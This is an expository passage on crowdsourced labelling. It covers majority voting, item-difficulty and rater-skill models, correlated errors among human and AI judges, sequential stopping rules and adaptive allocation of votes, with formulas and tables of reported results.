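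Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis make the same point by assuming a probability distribution for p_i before any votes arrive. If the distribution is symmetric around one half, the probability that the majority is right stays at exactly 50% however lopsided the vote, because a 9–1 result fits p_i = 0.9 and p_i = 0.1 equally well. If we instead assume Beta(2,1), which has a mean of two thirds, the majority in a 3–1 vote is right with probability two thirds. The increase comes from assuming that raters are usually right, which has to be based on something other than the votes.

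It can come from items with known answers. If the company collects seven votes on each of 200 such items, it can draw one, three or five of the seven at random and count how often their majority is right. Even two votes per known item are informative. They give the average accuracy p and the share of items on which both votes are right, which is the mean of p_i². From these two numbers, Liu derives the tightest possible limits on majority accuracy. For three votes they are

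lowest = s + 2(p − s)²/(1 − p), highest = 3s − 2s²/p

where s is the share with both votes right. With an average of 0.8 and 73% agreement, s is 0.667 and three-vote accuracy must lie between 0.844 and 0.889. So two votes per known item almost settle the value of a third. They say very little about large k, because the limits for an unlimited number of votes are 0.77 and 1.00.

Three votes are also certain to beat one, whatever the spread of difficulty, if p is above one half and pairs of votes with exactly one right are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. Liu checked the method on yes-or-no questions put to small language models. In two settings, the method used two answers per question to calculate that three votes would add at least 0.70 and 0.72 points, and the observed gains were 3.22 and 4.65. In another comparison, one model trailed a second by 0.86 points on single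 answers but led it by 1.04 after five votes. The same could happen with two pools of raters, so the pool with the better individual record is not always the better choice for majority voting.

Items with known answers help only if they resemble the rest of the batch. Developers tend to write answer keys for clear cases, so the keys contain few of the misleading items that determine whether more votes are worthwhile.

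### Models that estimate difficulty from votes

Some methods try to get more information from ordinary votes by estimating each item's difficulty together with its label. Educational testing has long used item response theory to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from test results. With crowd labels, raters take the place of students and items take the place of questions, but the correct answers are unknown.

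Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced an influential version called GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. It assumes that rater j labels item i correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j × b_i))

where a_j is the rater's ability and b_i, always positive, is the easiness of the item. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with b_i = 1 and 55% of the time on one with b_i = 0.1. An ability of zero means guessing, and a negative ability means that the rater tends to give the opposite of the right answer.

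All of these quantities are unknown at the start, so the computer alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability of each label for each item from its current estimates of ability and difficulty. It then adjusts those estimates to make the observed votes as likely as possible given the label probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

With two labels that are equally likely beforehand, the log-odds in favour of label A are b_i × (total ability of those who chose A − total ability of those who chose B). Since b_i is positive, it changes how confident GLAD is in a label but never which label wins. If all raters are equally able, GLAD simply returns the majority's choice. Difficulty matters indirectly, because a mistake on a hard item counts less against a rater than a mistake on an easy one, and this improves the estimates of ability. (Raters'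 skill has its own part to play, apart from difficulty.)

Whitehill and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 raters and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good raters were right on 95% of the hard images and bad raters on 54%, and all raters were right on the easy ones. Majority voting mislabelled 11.2% of the images, a method that estimated ability but ignored difficulty mislabelled 8.4%, and GLAD mislabelled 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, which must be a mistake, because the majority would then almost never be wrong. A ratio of 1 to 25 would give an error of about 10%. The simulation therefore tests GLAD with a few good raters among many bad ones, which is a favourable case for it.

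The gain was smaller on real votes. Whitehill and colleagues asked crowd workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed genuine enjoyment, and compared the results with the labels of two certified experts. GLAD matched the experts on 78.12% of the photographs and the majority on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. The workers cast 3,572 votes, more than 22 per photograph. If all the photographs were equally hard, a majority with that accuracy would mean that raters were right only about 56% of the time. It seems more likely that most raters were right about many of the smiles and wrong about the rest.

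GLAD cannot describe a misleading item directly. For any rater with positive ability, even the hardest item has a P(correct) of at least one half. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, a paper earlier titled *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, use a more flexible equation:

P(correct) = g_i + (1 − g_i) / (1 + e^(−s_i × (a_j − d_i)))

Here d_i is the item's difficulty, g_i is the chance of guessing the right label, and s_i, called discrimination, is how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones. Each rater has two abilities, one for items whose true answer is yes and one for those whose true answer is no, since a dentist might rarely miss a decayed tooth but often see decay where there is none. When g_i is zero and d_i exceeds a_j, the rater's probability of being right is below one half. If s_i is also 1, a rater of ability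 1 is right 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time on one of difficulty 2.

Han and colleagues fitted several versions of the model to dentists' readings of X-rays and to the textual entailment votes of Snow and colleagues. The version with difficulty, discrimination and two abilities per rater, but without guessing, predicted held-out votes best on both datasets. The standard model, which treats all items as equally hard, predicted too many items with middling splits. These results are good evidence that items differ in difficulty. They are weaker evidence that modelling difficulty gives better labels, because a model can predict votes well and still be wrong about the truth, and because no version reproduced the entailment votes closely.

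Wullschleger and colleagues compared inferred labels with known answers on six datasets. Item response models scored best on four, slightly ahead of the next-best method. To test how well difficulty can be estimated from votes alone, the researchers fitted each model with and without the true labels and compared the estimates. The estimates of rater ability were nearly the same on five of the six datasets. Estimates of difficulty were less reliable, and discrimination and guessing were even harder to recover. This makes sense because a rater may label hundreds of items, while an item often receives only three to ten votes.

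These models still have to assume that the crowd is usually right. Reversing every label, ability and difficulty in the simpler item response models leaves the fit unchanged, so Wullschleger and colleagues start their calculations from the majority vote to avoid the reversed solution. Han and colleagues exclude raters who are wrong more often than chance. *CleanPatrick* (2025), which applied a version of GLAD to 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers, assumes that most workers are not adversarial. A model can then overrule the majority on an item if the raters who did best on other items are in the minority. But if able and weak raters alike prefer the fluent wrong answer, the model will return it too.

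## What if raters differ in skill or make the same mistakes?

Some raters are careful, some are careless and some click at random. If the company draws raters at random for each pair, these differences don't change the accuracy of majority voting. Each vote is still right with the average probability p, so M_k(p) still applies to equally hard items. But majority voting counts all votes equally, even though a good rater's vote is stronger evidence than a bad rater's.

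Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (probability 0.324), if the best rater and exactly one other are right (0.432), or if only the two weaker raters are right (0.036), for a total of 0.792. The best rater alone would give the company more accurate labels at a third of the price.

### Weighting votes by skill

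If two answers are equally likely beforehand and raters differ in skill, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by its own rater's ratio, p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that this is the best possible rule when votes are independent and the raters' accuracies are known. In the example, the best rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has 0.41. The two weaker raters' combined weight is only 0.81, so the weighted vote always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time. Six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 would all have to agree to overrule one with an accuracy of 0.9. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets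 a negative weight, so that rater's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Weighting makes no difference among three raters of similar skill. Two raters at 0.75 exactly balance one at 0.9, because their ratios are 3 and 3 and the best rater's is 9. If the two are any better than that, they can overrule the third, and the weighted result is the same as the majority's. Ipeirotis and colleagues consider three raters with accuracies p − d, p and p + d, whose majority accuracy is

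3p² − 2p³ + (2p − 1)d²

Suppose three raters make independent errors and have accuracies of p − d, p and p + d. Their majority vote is more accurate than the best rater if d is below about 0.05 at p = 0.6, 0.09 at 0.7, 0.10 at 0.8 and 0.08 at 0.9. Voting is therefore better for raters at 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78, but the best rater alone is better when the accuracies are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. In practice, the best rater may not have time to label everything, and the company may not know who the best rater is.

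### Learning skill from overlapping votes

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the true answers. Their application was patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently. For two possible answers, the method works as follows:

1. Start from the vote shares. If two of three raters chose A, treat A as correct with probability two thirds.
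2. Score every rater against these provisional answers. Estimate how often the rater chooses A when A is correct and B when B is correct, and estimate how common each answer is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, using the raters' estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The later GLAD model also includes item difficulty in this kind of calculation. Keeping a separate accuracy rate for each answer matters when raters favour one answer. Suppose a rater labels 95% of A items correctly but only 60% of B items. A vote for A multiplies the odds of A by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A vote for B divides them by 0.60/0.05 = 12, because this rater rarely chooses B by mistake.

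The method depends on raters labelling some of the same items. If raters x and y err independently, and are equally accurate on both answers, their agreement rate A_xy satisfies

2A_xy − 1 = (2p_x − 1)(2p_y − 1)

Two raters provide one equation with two unknowns. A third rater who shares items with both brings the count to three equations and three unknowns, so we can solve for each accuracy:

(2p_x − 1)² = (2A_xy − 1)(2A_xz − 1) / (2A_yz − 1)

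In the example with one rater at 0.9 and two at 0.6, the best rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 52% of the time. From these rates, the formula correctly gives 0.9 for the best rater. But with 100 shared items, chance typically moves an agreement rate by about five points, so a gap of six points is easy to miss. With single labelling, no two raters share an item, so the votes contain no information about skill. Even with plenty of overlap, the method has to assume that raters are mostly right, as the models of item difficulty do.

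### Test questions with known answers

Test questions avoid both problems, even when only one rater labels each item. The company mixes items with known answers into each rater's work and scores the rater on them. Each test question uses up a vote that could have gone to an item with an unknown answer. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) worked out how many test questions to use when raters estimate numbers, such as prices.

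Say each rater answers L questions, of which c are test questions. In the simplest version, every rater has a constant personal bias, which the company estimates from the test questions and then subtracts. The average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

(1 + 1/c) / (L − c)

More test questions reduce the numerator by giving a better measure of the bias, but they also reduce the denominator by leaving fewer useful answers. The best number of test questions, c, is roughly √L. For L = 100, the exact formula gives nine, rising to about 15 if raters differ in how erratic they are as well as in their bias.

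Fewer test questions are needed if the company estimates skill and answers together, as Dawid and Skene did, and includes the test questions in the calculation. The best number is then about L/√n, where n is the number of items with unknown answers. That is about three when L is 100 and n is 1,000. But so few are enough only if the model of the raters is right. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased raters and used a model that ignored bias, the joint method needed almost half of all questions to be test questions and still did worse than scoring the raters first. They also tried the rules on 155 students' guesses of household prices and 386 people's forecasts of American football scores. The rules matched the football data well. For the prices, they gave slightly too few test questions, but this reduced accuracy only a little.

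Votes contain less information than numerical estimates, so ten test questions can't rank decent raters precisely. A rater with an accuracy of 0.7 gets all ten right about 3% of the time, and the weight formula would give that rater's vote infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every rater's record prevents this, and reduces the weight to ln 11, or 2.4. Ten questions are better for finding people who click at random, since only about 5% of them will get eight or more right.

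### How many votes can weighting save?

The possible saving depends on how unequal the raters are. Karger, Oh and Shah (2014), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, measure the quality of a crowd by

q = average of (2p − 1)² over raters

and assume equally hard items. Their main example is a crowd in which a share q of the raters are always right and the rest guess. If q is 0.2, average accuracy is 0.6, and majority voting needs 67 votes per item for 95% accuracy. Someone who knew which raters were reliable would have to guess only on items that no reliable rater had seen. The error would be ½(1 − q)^k, and 11 votes would be enough. If every rater were at 0.6 instead, the average would be the same but q would be only 0.04, and no weighting could reduce the 67.

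Karger and colleagues get much of this saving without knowing which raters are reliable. The company chooses the number of votes per item, k, and the number of items per rater, b, and then assigns items to raters at random. With 1,000 pairs, three votes each and batches of 30, it needs 100 raters. Under random assignment, each rater shares items with many different raters, so evidence about one rater also helps to assess others who never shared an item with them.

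The algorithm then counts a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and alternates between computing two sums. An item's score is the sum of its votes, each multiplied by the rater's current reliability. A rater's reliability is the sum, over that rater's items, of the vote multiplied by the item's score, so it rises when the rater agrees with the others. The score used to compute a rater's reliability leaves out that rater's own vote, which would otherwise count as evidence of the rater's own reliability. After several rounds, each item takes the label with the larger weighted total.

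To keep the error below ε, this method needs a number of votes per item proportional to (1/q) × ln(1/ε). For the least favourable crowds, majority voting needs a number proportional to (1/q²) × ln(1/ε). If all raters are equally skilled, q equals (2p − 1)², and the number of votes majority voting needs also scales with 1/q. Karger and colleagues also prove that choosing which items get more votes as answers arrive cannot improve the worst-case scaling, provided raters are anonymous and do not return.

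These are statements about scaling, and they are a poor guide to the actual number of votes. For q = 0.2 and 95% accuracy, the number that the theory guarantees to be enough is about 590 per item. The algorithm also needs enough overlap to learn from, roughly

(k − 1)(b − 1)q² > 1

With three votes per item and batches of 30, q must exceed 0.13. Below that threshold, further rounds increase the error, and majority voting performs just as well. The 2011 version of *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* reports a test in which 28 Mechanical Turk workers compared colours in 50 tasks. With their q of about 0.175, the theory predicted an advantage over majority voting from about five votes per task, but the advantage appeared at about eight, which is more than most dataset builders collect.

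### When plain majority voting is already optimal

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, ask when majority voting matches the best possible method on every single item. Their main results are for equally skilled raters and two possible answers. If raters are equally accurate on both answers, majority voting is optimal exactly when

1 − p < share of items where A is correct < p

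With an odd number of votes, the smallest possible lead is one vote, which multiplies the odds in favour of the majority answer by p/(1 − p), where p is each rater's accuracy. The majority answer should win as long as this factor is greater than the prior odds of the other answer. If only 10% of comments are offensive, raters must be more than 90% accurate before a one-vote majority for "offensive" is enough. When raters compare two chatbot answers that the company shows in random order, each position holds the better answer half the time, so a one-vote majority is enough for any p above one half.

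Majority voting can fail if raters favour the answer in one position. Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time when the first answer is better and 60% when the second is. A 2–1 vote for the first answer has probability proportional to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the first is better and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 if the second is. The second answer is therefore more likely to be right, even though it lost the vote. Choosing the first answer only when all three raters choose it gives an accuracy of 83%, against 81% for the majority.

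Purificato and colleagues also compared majority voting with more complicated methods on six real datasets. One of these methods, iterative weighted majority voting (IWMV), repeatedly updates the labels and the raters' weights.

| Dataset | Votes per item | Majority | IWMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 5 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| SP_amt | 20 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| ZC_in | 5 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MS | 4 | 70.7% | 79.9% |
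| CF_amt | 20 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| D-Product | 3 | 90.5% | 92.8% |

The two methods tie on the two datasets that have 20 votes per item, and weighting does better on all four that have three to five. So weighting seems most useful with the number of votes that dataset builders normally collect. The gain is only one to two points on three of those four datasets. The largest gain is on MS, a task with ten possible answers, which the two-answer theory does not cover.

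The experiments are weaker evidence on Dawid–Skene. It scored 94.0% on D-Product, the best result there, but 50.2% on SP and 10.3% on MS, about what guessing would achieve. Purificato and colleagues do not explain these scores, and a fault in the software or its settings seems more likely than a failure of the method. They also state in the text that D-Product meets their condition, but report in the results table that it doesn't. Their "optimal" benchmark for real data gives every rater the same average error rates, so IWMV can beat it on SP, by 90.4% to 89.1%, and matching the benchmark doesn't prove that individual weights are useless.

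### When raters share mistakes

All of these methods assume that raters err independently on each item. But raters whose instructions favour detail may all choose the longer of two answers, even when the extra length is padding. Raters from the same background may misread the same joke, and raters who consult the same chatbot will repeat its errors.

Hard items also make errors coincide, because every rater is more likely to get them wrong. The votes can look the same whether the cause is difficulty or a bad instruction, since a bad instruction given to every rater also lowers p_i on the items it affects. Better instructions or a more varied group of raters can remove a shared cause, but they won't make items easier if everyone finds them hard.

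Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If r is the same for every pair of raters, the share of correct votes on an item has the variance

p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)r)

Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

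Five votes with r = 0.2 count as about 2.8 independent votes. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.2 even a thousand votes count as fewer than five. Differences in item difficulty alone can produce this much correlation, since they give r = Var(p_i)/(p(1 − p)). In the Beta(4,1) batch, r is one sixth, so five votes count as three and no number of votes can count as more than six.

This formula gives the variance of the vote share, which does not fully determine majority accuracy. Accuracy depends on how often the correct share of votes falls below one half. Six independent votes at p = 0.8 would have a majority accuracy of 94.2%, which happens to be close to the Beta(4,1) batch's limit of 93.75%. In another batch, raters might be correct with probability 0.963 on half the items and 0.637 on the other half. The average and r are the same, but every item is above one half, so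 majority accuracy approaches 100% as raters are added.

Shared mistakes also bias methods that infer skill from agreement. Suppose three raters are each 70% accurate, but two of them copy the same chatbot and always give the same answer. The copiers agree with each other 100% of the time and with the independent rater 58% of the time. The formula for three raters then estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the independent rater's at 58%. Weighting votes by these estimates would always select the copiers' answer, so the result would be no more accurate than a single rater.

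### Panels of AI judges

Several AI models now often vote in place of people. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that models share many of their mistakes, although this practice assumes that models from different companies make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

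In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions with 100 human labels each. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on pairs of chatbot answers. The first row below shows Kohli's results for a textual entailment task, and the other rows show results from Hossain and colleagues.

| Judges | Task | r | Effective votes | Average judge | Majority |
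|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | Entailment | 0.39 | 2.2 | 68% | 72.0% |
| Five small open models | RewardBench | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| The same three | Safety comparisons | 0.60 | 1.4 | 71% | 68.0% |
| Eleven models of mixed strength | RewardBench | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

On the safety comparisons, the majority vote of three leading models was less accurate than the average single model. On RewardBench, the mixed panel had far more effective votes than the three leading models but was slightly less accurate, because many of its members were weak.

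Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% on entailment. When all nine of the actual judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the majority's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7%, as might be expected, since it infers skill from agreement. Differences in difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. This may be an underestimate, because the questions that confuse AI models aren't necessarily the ones people disagree about.

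Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the correlation among the strongest models. If 4% of the key's answers were wrong, and three judges each made independent mistakes on another 4% of items, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate with r = 0.46. There is no evidence that RewardBench has this many errors, but the example shows that a few errors in the key can greatly change r when judges are rarely wrong. Other causes are just as hard to separate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and lists overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and shared training among the possible reasons.

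People's errors seem to be less correlated. Kohli estimates that ten human votes amount to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which implies an r of about 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison somewhat favors people, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the human majority and simulated the ten votes by drawing from the 100 labels. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, with similar results. Ratings from a single GPT-5 judge followed the average of the human participants about as closely as the mean of two randomly chosen people did. Adding people improved the match substantially, while adding AI judges improved it only a little.

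One good AI judge may therefore replace one or two human votes, but a large AI panel is a poor substitute for a large human one. At r = 0.39, an unlimited number of AI judges is worth at most 2.6 votes. If the company has already bought one AI vote per pair, its next vote should probably come from a person, even at a much higher price. Human votes matter even more when the labels will be used to compare AI models. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

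Hossain and colleagues recommend first collecting a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and the errors judges share, and to choose the voting method. Their selection method needs about 100 trusted labels. That is enough to notice that a judge is only 70% accurate, but a judge with 92% accuracy makes about eight mistakes on 100 items, which is too few to show reliably whether other judges make the same mistakes.

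## Should every item get the same number of votes?

If a company buys three votes for every pair, the third vote often can't change the label, because two raters who agree already form a majority. The company can instead ask two raters and add a third only if they disagree. Every pair still gets the label that three votes would have given it, so accuracy stays at M_3(p).

Two raters differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected cost per item is

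2 + 2p(1 − p) votes

If the company stops as soon as two raters agree, it needs an average of 2.32 votes per pair at p = 0.8, so 3,000 votes cover about 1,290 pairs instead of 1,000, with the same 89.6% accuracy. If items differ in difficulty, the average is 3 − A votes, where A is pairwise agreement. With two possible labels and independent raters, A is at least one half, so the company uses at least a sixth fewer votes on average. With a majority of five, the company can stop as soon as three raters agree, which takes an average of 3.63 votes at p = 0.8.

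### Stopping at a lead

Another rule has no fixed number of votes at all. The company keeps buying votes until one answer leads the other by δ votes. With δ = 2, it can buy votes in pairs. Both raters are right with probability p², both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and otherwise they split and the count returns to a tie. A tie puts the company back where it started, so accuracy depends only on how p² compares with (1 − p)²:

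accuracy = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

At p = 0.8, the lead rule's accuracy is 0.64/0.68 = 94.1%. Each pair of votes settles the item with probability 0.68, so the company needs 1/0.68 = 1.47 pairs on average, or 2.94 votes. A majority of five fixed votes is 94.2% accurate, so the lead rule is almost as accurate with about 40% fewer votes. It also uses 19% fewer votes than a majority of five that stops once one label has three votes.

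For any δ, take a sequence of votes that ends with the right answer δ ahead, and reverse every vote in it. The reversed sequence ends with the wrong answer δ ahead, and the original is more probable by the factor (p/(1 − p))^δ. This holds for every such sequence, so the odds of a correct label are also (p/(1 − p))^δ, and

accuracy = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)

The cost follows from the average movement of the count. Each vote moves the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average. The final lead is δ if the label is right and −δ if it is wrong, which averages δ(2 × accuracy − 1). Dividing the distance by the speed gives

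expected votes = δ × (2 × accuracy − 1) / (2p − 1)

At p = ½ this formula gives 0/0, but the expected number of votes is δ². The table shows what the rule needs to reach at least 95% accuracy.

| p | Fixed votes for 95% | Lead needed | Expected votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67 | 8 | 37.0 | 96.2% |
| 0.7 | 17 | 4 | 9.3 | 96.7% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 4.8 | 98.5% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 98.8% |

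Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis point out that this is a case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer votes on average. The proof applies when p is known and the same for every item.

The formulas also show which raters to hire. In a case from a bank, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis compare junior investigators, who judge 74.7% of money-laundering alerts correctly, with senior ones, who judge 84.0% correctly and cost 1.5 times as much per vote. For 98% accuracy, the juniors need a lead of four and 7.89 votes per alert, while the seniors need a lead of three and 4.35 votes, which makes the seniors 17% cheaper per alert. But the calculation applies each pool's average accuracy to every alert, so it doesn't account for the hard alerts that a bank would worry about most.

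Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis tested the lead rule and ordinary majorities with early stopping on the Bluebirds dataset, which has 108 images with 39 crowd votes each. The average vote is 63.6% accurate, and most workers are wrong on about a third of the images. For each test, they drew votes at random from an image's 39.

| Rule | Votes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 2.40 | 68.3% |
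| Majority of 5 | 3.86 | 70.8% |
| Majority of 7 | 5.32 | 72.3% |
| Lead of 2 | 3.41 | 70.8% |
| Lead of 3 | 6.50 | 73.9% |
| Lead of 4 | 10.02 | 75.5% |

Stopping when one label leads by two votes is as accurate as a majority of five and uses 12% fewer votes, compared with 19% fewer at p = 0.8. Requiring a lead of four gives 75.5% accuracy, compared with about 90% if every image were equally hard. Even larger leads must eventually bring accuracy back down towards two thirds, because most workers are right on only two thirds of the images.

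Random draws also make the votes independent, which real votes may not be. For a lead of three and p = 0.75, the formula predicts 96.4% accuracy. In a separate simulation with those settings, accuracy was 94.3% when each vote had a 10% chance of copying the one before, and 88.4% when the chance was 30%. Copies of a wrong vote can build a lead quickly, so the rule stops before other raters can correct the mistake.

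### Hard items use up the votes

The lead rule spends little on easy items, but it spends most on items where raters are close to guessing. Here is what a lead of three does to items of different difficulty:

| Item accuracy p_i | Expected votes | Accuracy of the label | Points gained per extra vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 99.9% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 8.1 | 77.1% | 2.4 |
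| 0.5 | 9.0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 8.1 | 22.9% | −2.4 |

In the earlier batch, 47% of the items are obvious and raters guess at random on the rest. Collecting votes until one label leads by three takes 6.2 votes per item on average, and 77% of those votes go to the items where raters are guessing, where they add nothing. About 13% of those items are still undecided after 15 votes.

When some items are harder than others, a long contest suggests that the result is less reliable. If p, the chance that a vote is correct, is the same for every item, only the lead matters, and a 4–2 result is as reliable as 2–0. But if p is 0.9 for half the items and 0.6 for the rest, the winner of a 2–0 vote is right 87% of the time and the winner of a 4–2 vote only 75%, because the easy items rarely get as far as 4–2. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis account for this by starting with a beta distribution for p_i, the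 value of p for item i, and updating it after every vote, which gives a running estimate of quality and of the votes still needed. On the Bluebirds dataset, with voting stopped at a lead of two and every value of p_i equally likely at the start, they predicted 3.14 votes for a new image and 3.74 more for one tied at 5–5. The actual averages were 3.41 and 3.68, so an image tied after ten votes was no closer to a decision than a new one.

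The obvious remedy is to cap the number of votes per item. ("Ask two, add a third if they differ" requires a lead of two, with a cap of three.) Suppose the company wants a lead of three but stops at nine votes and takes whichever answer is ahead. On items that each rater labels correctly with probability 0.8, the cap lowers accuracy from 98.5% to 97.5% and barely changes the average number of votes. On items where each vote is a coin toss, it lowers the average from 9.0 votes to 6.5. The cap also helps identify doubtful items, because 32% of the coin tosses reach nine votes without a lead of three, compared with only 5% of the items at 0.8. If the two kinds are equally common, about six in seven of the items that end without that lead are coin tosses.

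How to handle an unsettled item depends on why the company wanted the label. A reported comment can go to an experienced moderator. When raters compare two chatbot answers, a near-tie may mean that the answers are about equally good, and the company can simply record that. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis also mention accepting the minority's answer on items where raters are usually wrong, but votes alone cannot show which items those are.

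The company can also stop collecting votes on an item before the cap, once the next votes would cost more than the improvement is worth. Suppose each vote costs 10 cents. If each vote on an item has a 0.8 chance of being correct, going from one vote to three adds 9.6 points of accuracy for 20 cents, which is worthwhile if a correct label is worth more than about $2. If the chance is 0.55, the same two votes add 2.5 points, so a correct label has to be worth more than about $8.

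### Choosing which items to relabel

The rules so far treat each item separately. A company with a fixed number of extra votes has to rank its items to decide which gets the next one. Under the heading "What Not To Do", Ipeirotis and colleagues tried the seemingly natural method of choosing the items with the most mixed votes, measured by entropy (which is highest at an even split).

Entropy measures how mixed the votes are, not how doubtful the label is. At p = 0.6, a 3–0 vote has zero entropy, but its winner is right only 77% of the time. A 600–400 vote has close to the highest possible entropy, but its winner is almost certainly right. In a simulation at p = 0.6, using entropy to choose which item to label next helped at first but later did worse than giving every item the same number of votes. This method kept adding votes to a few items whose votes would always be mixed, and it never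 returned to items that three raters had all labeled wrong.

A better score takes the number of votes into account. Ipeirotis and colleagues start by treating every share of raters who would choose A as equally likely. After a votes for A and b for B, that share follows the distribution Beta(a + 1, b + 1). The item's uncertainty is the probability that the share really lies on the losing side of one half:

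| Votes | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.31 |
| 6–4 | 0.27 |
| 3–0 | 0.06 |
| 600–400 | almost 0 |

The next votes go to the 2–1 items. As their scores drop below 0.06, votes start going to the 3–0 items, including those that all three raters got wrong.

Ipeirotis and colleagues also used the model they were training. They fitted ten decision trees to the current labels and gave priority to items on which the trees' average prediction was close to 50%. A wrong label tends to make the model's predictions for nearby items less certain, so uncertain predictions point to likely mistakes. The best methods combined this uncertainty with uncertainty about the votes. One scored each item by the square root of the product of the two uncertainties, which is low if either uncertainty is low.

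The experiment used eight datasets with simulated votes at p = 0.6. Every item began with three votes, and each method then added two at a time. The researchers measured the trained models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

| How to choose the next item | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Equal votes for all | 0.770 |
| Beta posterior | 0.789 |
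| Model's doubt | 0.809 |
| Both combined | 0.823 |

Allocating votes by the beta posterior beat equal allocation on all eight datasets, as did combining it with model uncertainty. Model uncertainty alone did worse than equal allocation on one dataset. But every simulated vote had the same chance of being right, so the experiment included no items on which raters are equally likely to choose either label. On such an item, the beta score never settles, however many votes arrive, and the item keeps returning to the front of the queue. The company therefore still needs to cap the number of votes per item, even though the beta posterior fixes the fault in entropy.

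### Giving votes where they add most

Sameki, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *BUOCA*, rank items by how much extra votes would improve their labels rather than by how uncertain those labels are. Their algorithm gives every item one vote, then repeatedly gives two more to whichever item's majority accuracy would rise the most. Suppose four pairs have item accuracies of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The first two extra votes go to the pair at 0.8 (a gain of 9.6 points), the next two to the pair at 0.6 (4.8), the next two to the pair at 0.8 again (4.6), and the last two to the pair at 0.95 (4.3). The pair at 0.5 gets none, because votes on it are no better than coin tosses. Those eight votes add 23.3 points in total, while two extra votes for each pair would add 18.7. Sameki and colleagues prove that this method is optimal at every budget if votes are independent, because the gains on each item keep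 shrinking.

But the algorithm needs to know each p_i. Sameki and colleagues estimate it in a pilot, as the share of five or seven workers who agree with an expert. This estimate is rough because an item with a p_i of 0.8 gets seven correct votes out of seven 21% of the time, and its p_i is then estimated as 1. The pilot items already have expert labels, so the allocation is useful only if it carries over to new items. They therefore train a second model to predict from an item's features whether it needs one, three, five or seven votes. For tweets about presidential candidates, the features include capital letters, emoticons and other signs of sarcasm. For images of cells, they include the shape that a first worker drew and how long the drawing took.

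Sameki and colleagues report savings of up to 49 percentage points of the labelling budget with no loss of accuracy. However, their algorithm gives a single vote to easy items. It does the same for items that most workers get wrong, because extra votes would only make their labels worse. A model trained on these allocations learns to treat both kinds alike, although the second kind needs an expert.

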